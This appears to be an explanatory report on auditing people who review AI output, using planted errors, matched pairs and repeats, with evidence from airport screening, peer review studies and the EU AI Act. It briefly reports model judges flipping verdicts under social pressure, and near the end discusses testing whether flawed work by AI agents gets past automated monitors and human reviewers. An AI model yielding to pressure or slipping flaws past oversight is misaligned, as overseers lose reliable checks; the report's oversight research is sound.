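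The models' weakness was social pressure. When the experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. This matters less in bulk labelling, where nobody disputes the judge's verdict, than in settings where another model or a user does.

Model judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had AI reviewers assess 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. Having a language model rewrite the papers without adding research raised the AI scores by 0.45 points on average.

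In the conference's real reviews, some of which came from AI, human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did (AUC 82 against 71). This is weaker evidence for the human reviewers' judgment than it looks, because the organisers consulted the human reviews when deciding what to accept, and acceptance doesn't prove that a paper is good.

Shared errors limit what a developer gains by asking again. If n raters each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between their errors is c, the typical error of their average is

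s × √[c + (1 − c) / n]

Suppose, for illustration, that a person's typical error is 2 points with a correlation of 0.1, and a model's is 1 point with a correlation of 0.9 between repeated runs.

| Number of verdicts averaged | People | One model, run repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

The model is better than any one person and slightly better than a group of five, but a group of ten is better than the model, however many times it is run. The group would lose that advantage if its members shared most of their biases, as raters with the same instructions and working conditions might. The model is also far cheaper.

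An automated process can also spread a single fault across many labels. Wu mentions UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with ratings from a language model, in which a scoring bug went unnoticed for months. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. But a developer can run thousands of paired tests on a model judge overnight, with no risk that it will remember the first half of a pair, and can then correct the judge once for all its future labels. Corrections to human reviewers have to be repeated because the workforce changes every month.

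The method of Chew and Williams suggests a way to combine model and human labels. A model judge could label 100,000 comparisons, human raters could label a random 10,000 of them, and an expert panel could decide 2,500 of those 10,000. The raters' labels would help locate the model's errors, and the panel's verdicts would help locate the raters' errors. This works only if the raters don't see the model's verdicts, since otherwise they may copy its errors.

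## What would a standing audit of reviewers involve?

An estimate of reviewers' errors goes out of date as people leave and instructions change. A standing audit keeps it current by mixing a few test cases into every reviewer's ordinary work throughout the year. Some are matched pairs and identical repeats, as in the one-off studies. Others contain planted errors, which the auditor inserts to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes.

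### A week's test cases for 200 reviewers

Suppose an organisation has 200 reviewers, each of whom decides 1,000 cases a week at two minutes a case. If one case in twenty is a test, each reviewer gets 50 test cases a week, which the auditor might divide like this:

| Test cases per reviewer per week | What they measure | Margin of error for all 200 after a week | Time needed to judge one reviewer |
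|---|---|---|---|
| 12 matched pairs (24 cases) | Whether an irrelevant feature, such as a name, changes the verdict | 1.8 points on the net gap | 33 weeks (400 pairs) |
| 8 identical repeats | Whether the reviewer gives the same verdict twice | 2 points on repeat agreement | 3 weeks for a rough check (20 repeats) |
| 6 planted errors | How often the reviewer catches a known mistake | 3 points on the catch rate | 36 weeks (214 errors) |
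| 12 sound cases, which an expert has checked | How often the reviewer objects when nothing is wrong | 1.2 points on the false-alarm rate | Judged together with the planted errors |

The audit includes sound cases because, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection. When false alarms are uncommon, measuring a reviewer's ability precisely also requires more sound cases than faulty ones.

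The test cases take each reviewer 100 minutes a week. Across all 200 reviewers, that is 333 hours a week, or the work of ten reviewers. At $20 an hour, it would cost about $350,000 a year.

Somebody also has to write the cases. If the auditor shows each one to 20 reviewers, a week's supply is 60 planted errors, 120 sound cases and 120 pairs. At 15 minutes each, writing them takes 75 hours, which is enough work for two more staff. Sharing cases among reviewers also makes the results less precise, because some errors are much harder to spot than others and a week's 60 may happen to be an easy or a hard set. If the standard deviation of catch rates across errors is 25 points, the weekly margin of error grows from 3 points to about 7. Reporting once a month would bring it back to about 3.

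The auditor should start with the pooled results, broken down by type of task, software and time of day. If nearly everybody misses the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the instructions or the screen layout than any individual reviewer. Each reviewer sees only 24 planted errors a month, so someone who catches 44% in the long run will usually catch between 6 and 15 of them, a monthly score of 25% to 63%.

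A formal exam would be faster. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty and 100 clean cases would measure a reviewer's ability to tell the two apart (d′) with a standard error of about 0.25. For a reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases, one standard error either way corresponds to a catch rate between 40% and 60%. The exam would take less than seven hours. But the reviewer would know it was an exam, and half the cases would be faulty.

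### False weapons in real luggage

Airports already test baggage screeners with planted threats on a large scale. X-ray machines project pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto the images of bags, and screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. The machine then shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the projection, so the test doesn't let a real weapon through. An audit of people who review AI systems needs a similar safeguard, such as software that cancels any approval of a planted error before the approval takes effect.

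Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. It rises with the number of images according to a standard formula:

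r_k = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of the original test and r_k is the reliability of a test k times as long. On average, a test needed 125 images to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The researchers consider 0.7 enough for comparing groups or for a first indication. If a score has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8. An audit that plants six errors a week would need 21 weeks to reach 0.7 and 36 weeks to reach 0.8. These numbers could be quite different for reviewers of AI systems, who may vary more in ability than trained screeners do.

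Detecting a projected bomb is useful evidence only if it predicts detecting a real one. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projections had about 46% better odds of finding the item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. This moderate relationship held after allowing for the difficulty of the test and the type of item.

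Over the four years, screeners caught a growing share of the false threats. They may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images, since the airport was replacing as little as 10% of them a year. As average scores approached 90%, the differences between screeners shrank. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 required each screener to have seen 728 images, and none had seen that many. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when this happens.

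### How many planted errors do reviewers catch?

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors two points out and 55% of those four points out.

The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which corresponds to a d′ (ability) of 1.13 and a c (reluctance to object) of 0.72. If they had been willing to object to 30% of the correct ratings, the same ability would have let them catch about 73% of the errors. Training might raise d′, while lowering c may only require telling reviewers that false alarms do little harm, if that is true.

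The experts also didn't always act on what they noticed. After seeing the AI's output, they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with planted errors and 17% of cases without. An audit should therefore record both the reviewer's final decision and any doubts they expressed.

Software engineers have planted faults in programs since at least the 1970s, often to check whether automated tests would detect them. The method also gives an estimate of how many real faults remain. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted faults and also find 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the 12 are about 60% of the total, so the code had about 20 real faults and about 8 remain. This estimate is likely too low, because the faults people think of planting are often the obvious ones.

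Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. Litvak had created the seven they all missed by deleting something instead of inserting a mistake. People may also have difficulty finding omissions. The bad advice about the tenant's deposit contains this kind of error, since it leaves out a legal deadline but nothing on the page looks wrong.

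### When errors are rare

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the main cause is a change of threshold. People can still tell a target from a distractor about as well, but they demand more evidence before reporting one, so false alarms usually fall as misses rise. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices do.

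Most of this research is about searching images, and reading a chatbot's answer may be different. But if the effect carries over, the 44% catch rate overstates how many errors reviewers would catch in ordinary work, because about a quarter of the ratings those experts checked contained a planted error. The audit can also distort the result. If one real case in a thousand contains a serious error, adding six planted errors per thousand makes errors about seven times as common, and reviewers who notice may become more alert.

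Planted errors are better used to measure reviewers' vigilance than to improve it. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only one worked, inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An organisation that wants to catch more errors should consider a second, independent reviewer.

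Auditors also need to be careful about how they give feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each case whether they had been right. Repeated confirmation that no target was present seems to have led them to expect none. Feedback that emphasised misses had the opposite effect. At the end of each month, an auditor could therefore show reviewers the planted errors they missed, then check whether false alarms rise.

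Reviewers should face some planted errors with their usual AI tools switched off. Gan and Gan cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of procedures before they began using it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall. But an organisation whose emergency plan relies on people taking over when an AI checker fails should know how well they review without it.

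### Can reviewers spot the tests, and should they know?

Reviewers will recognise some test cases. In a survey that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of the false threats at one airport unrealistic. If reviewers take more care over cases they suspect, the audit will overstate how well they do ordinary work. An auditor can check how recognisable the test cases are by asking a few reviewers to sort them from real ones. If the reviewers do much better than chance, the test cases need rewriting. The airport scores predicted performance in covert tests despite the unrealistic images, so the results can still be useful when some test cases are unconvincing.

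Testing people in secret is hard to reconcile with their consent, but an organisation can keep secret only which cases are tests. The screeners in the airport study knew their employer was monitoring them with false threats. An organisation could tell reviewers that about one case in twenty is a test, what kinds of test it uses and what it will do with the results. It could also show them test cases it has retired. For paired tests, it need not name the feature it is varying until the round is over.

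Telling reviewers that some cases are tests may change their behaviour. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people who know they are being observed shift their threshold to avoid mistakes. But reviewers who can't tell which cases are tests have to apply the extra care to every case, so the audit still measures their ordinary work correctly. The organisation would probably welcome the extra care, at least until false alarms became a problem.

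Consent also matters for what the tests contain. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, that many content moderators already look at violence and child abuse, often without counselling. An auditor has no good reason to show them more of it, and can take repeats and pairs from the milder part of the queue.

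### Who takes the blame for a low score?

A low catch rate can be management's fault. The Supervisor's paper describes Polish job centres where advisers could override a program that sorted unemployed people into categories. The advisers were overworked and poorly trained, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees processed automated debt notices without proper review because targets rewarded volume. Planted errors would have exposed both failures, but a manager could have used the same results to dismiss the staff with the lowest catch rates.

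Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and EU rules require extra training for those below a threshold. Training is the more defensible response for reviewers of AI, since even a reliable score doesn't show why someone is missing errors. Before blaming anyone, the auditor could spend a week giving a randomly chosen half of the reviewers four minutes per case instead of two. If their catch rate rises sharply, the time limit is the problem. The organisation should also let reviewers challenge test cases, because some will turn out to have been wrongly labelled as erroneous or sound.

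Another danger is that passing the tests becomes the goal. A reviewer can raise their catch rate by objecting to everything, but their results on the sound cases will show this. Managers can raise it less obviously by letting the planted errors become easier or more familiar. A separate team should therefore write the errors, and somebody should compare the results with evidence that neither the reviewers nor the managers control. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record defects that come to light later in AI-generated work, how severe they were, how long they went unnoticed and whether a person had reviewed the work. If the catch rate on planted errors rises while just as many serious defects get past review, the tests have probably become too easy.

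### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the version on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

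None of this requires anyone to test the reviewers. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Gan and Gan note that the Act doesn't specify how to verify that competence. Awareness is also a weak standard, because a reviewer can pass a course on automation bias and still approve whatever the AI recommends. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce and that the Act puts too much responsibility on providers, when the design and setting of the work also cause the bias. Article 14 doesn't cover raters who produce training labels, because it concerns oversight of systems in use.

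Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to another law firm, VdA.

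No general AI standard seems to require tests of reviewers either. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, compared guidance relevant to AI in drug development, including two international AI standards. They found broad agreement on managing risk and keeping records, but little on how to show that a system that carries out many steps by itself has behaved acceptably. Their framework treats human review as a safeguard that an organisation must validate along with the rest of the process.

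Other industries have stricter rules. American clinical laboratories must analyze samples without being told the results, which the regulator already knows, and nuclear reactor operators take an operating test every year.

### Calls for compulsory tests

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine recommended that approval of high-risk systems include randomised trials of human oversight, to test whether people use a system's advice when it is good and reject it when it is bad. A system with biases that overseers couldn't correct would not be allowed in that form. In an experiment the article's author had run, people failed to learn to disregard bad algorithmic advice, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. Article 14 of the Act does not require such trials.

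A standing audit could show whether a particular company's reviewers are still catching errors two years after approval. A trial before approval could show only that oversight is possible with well-rested volunteers and a new system.

The Supervisor's paper lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from research by Sterz and others. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information, real authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. An inspector can check the first two largely by examining the software and documents. Planted errors test authority and intentions better, because they show whether overseers actually use the override button.

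*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls for a US government standard under which AI companies would report the results of such tests. One test would plant flaws in the work of AI agents inside the companies and measure the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Another would give senior staff flawed proposals on decisions reserved for them, such as whether to release a model, and count how many they reject.

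They report that outside testers have planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. No labelling firm or regulator appears to have published a standing audit of people who check AI.

Such a test could take a long time. At Anthropic, people review about 50 records of AI agents' activity a week, selected from roughly 100,000 that automated monitors flag. Planting a flaw in one in twenty of the reviewed records would produce about 130 test cases a year, enough to estimate the whole team's catch rate to within about 9 percentage points, but not to judge any one member.
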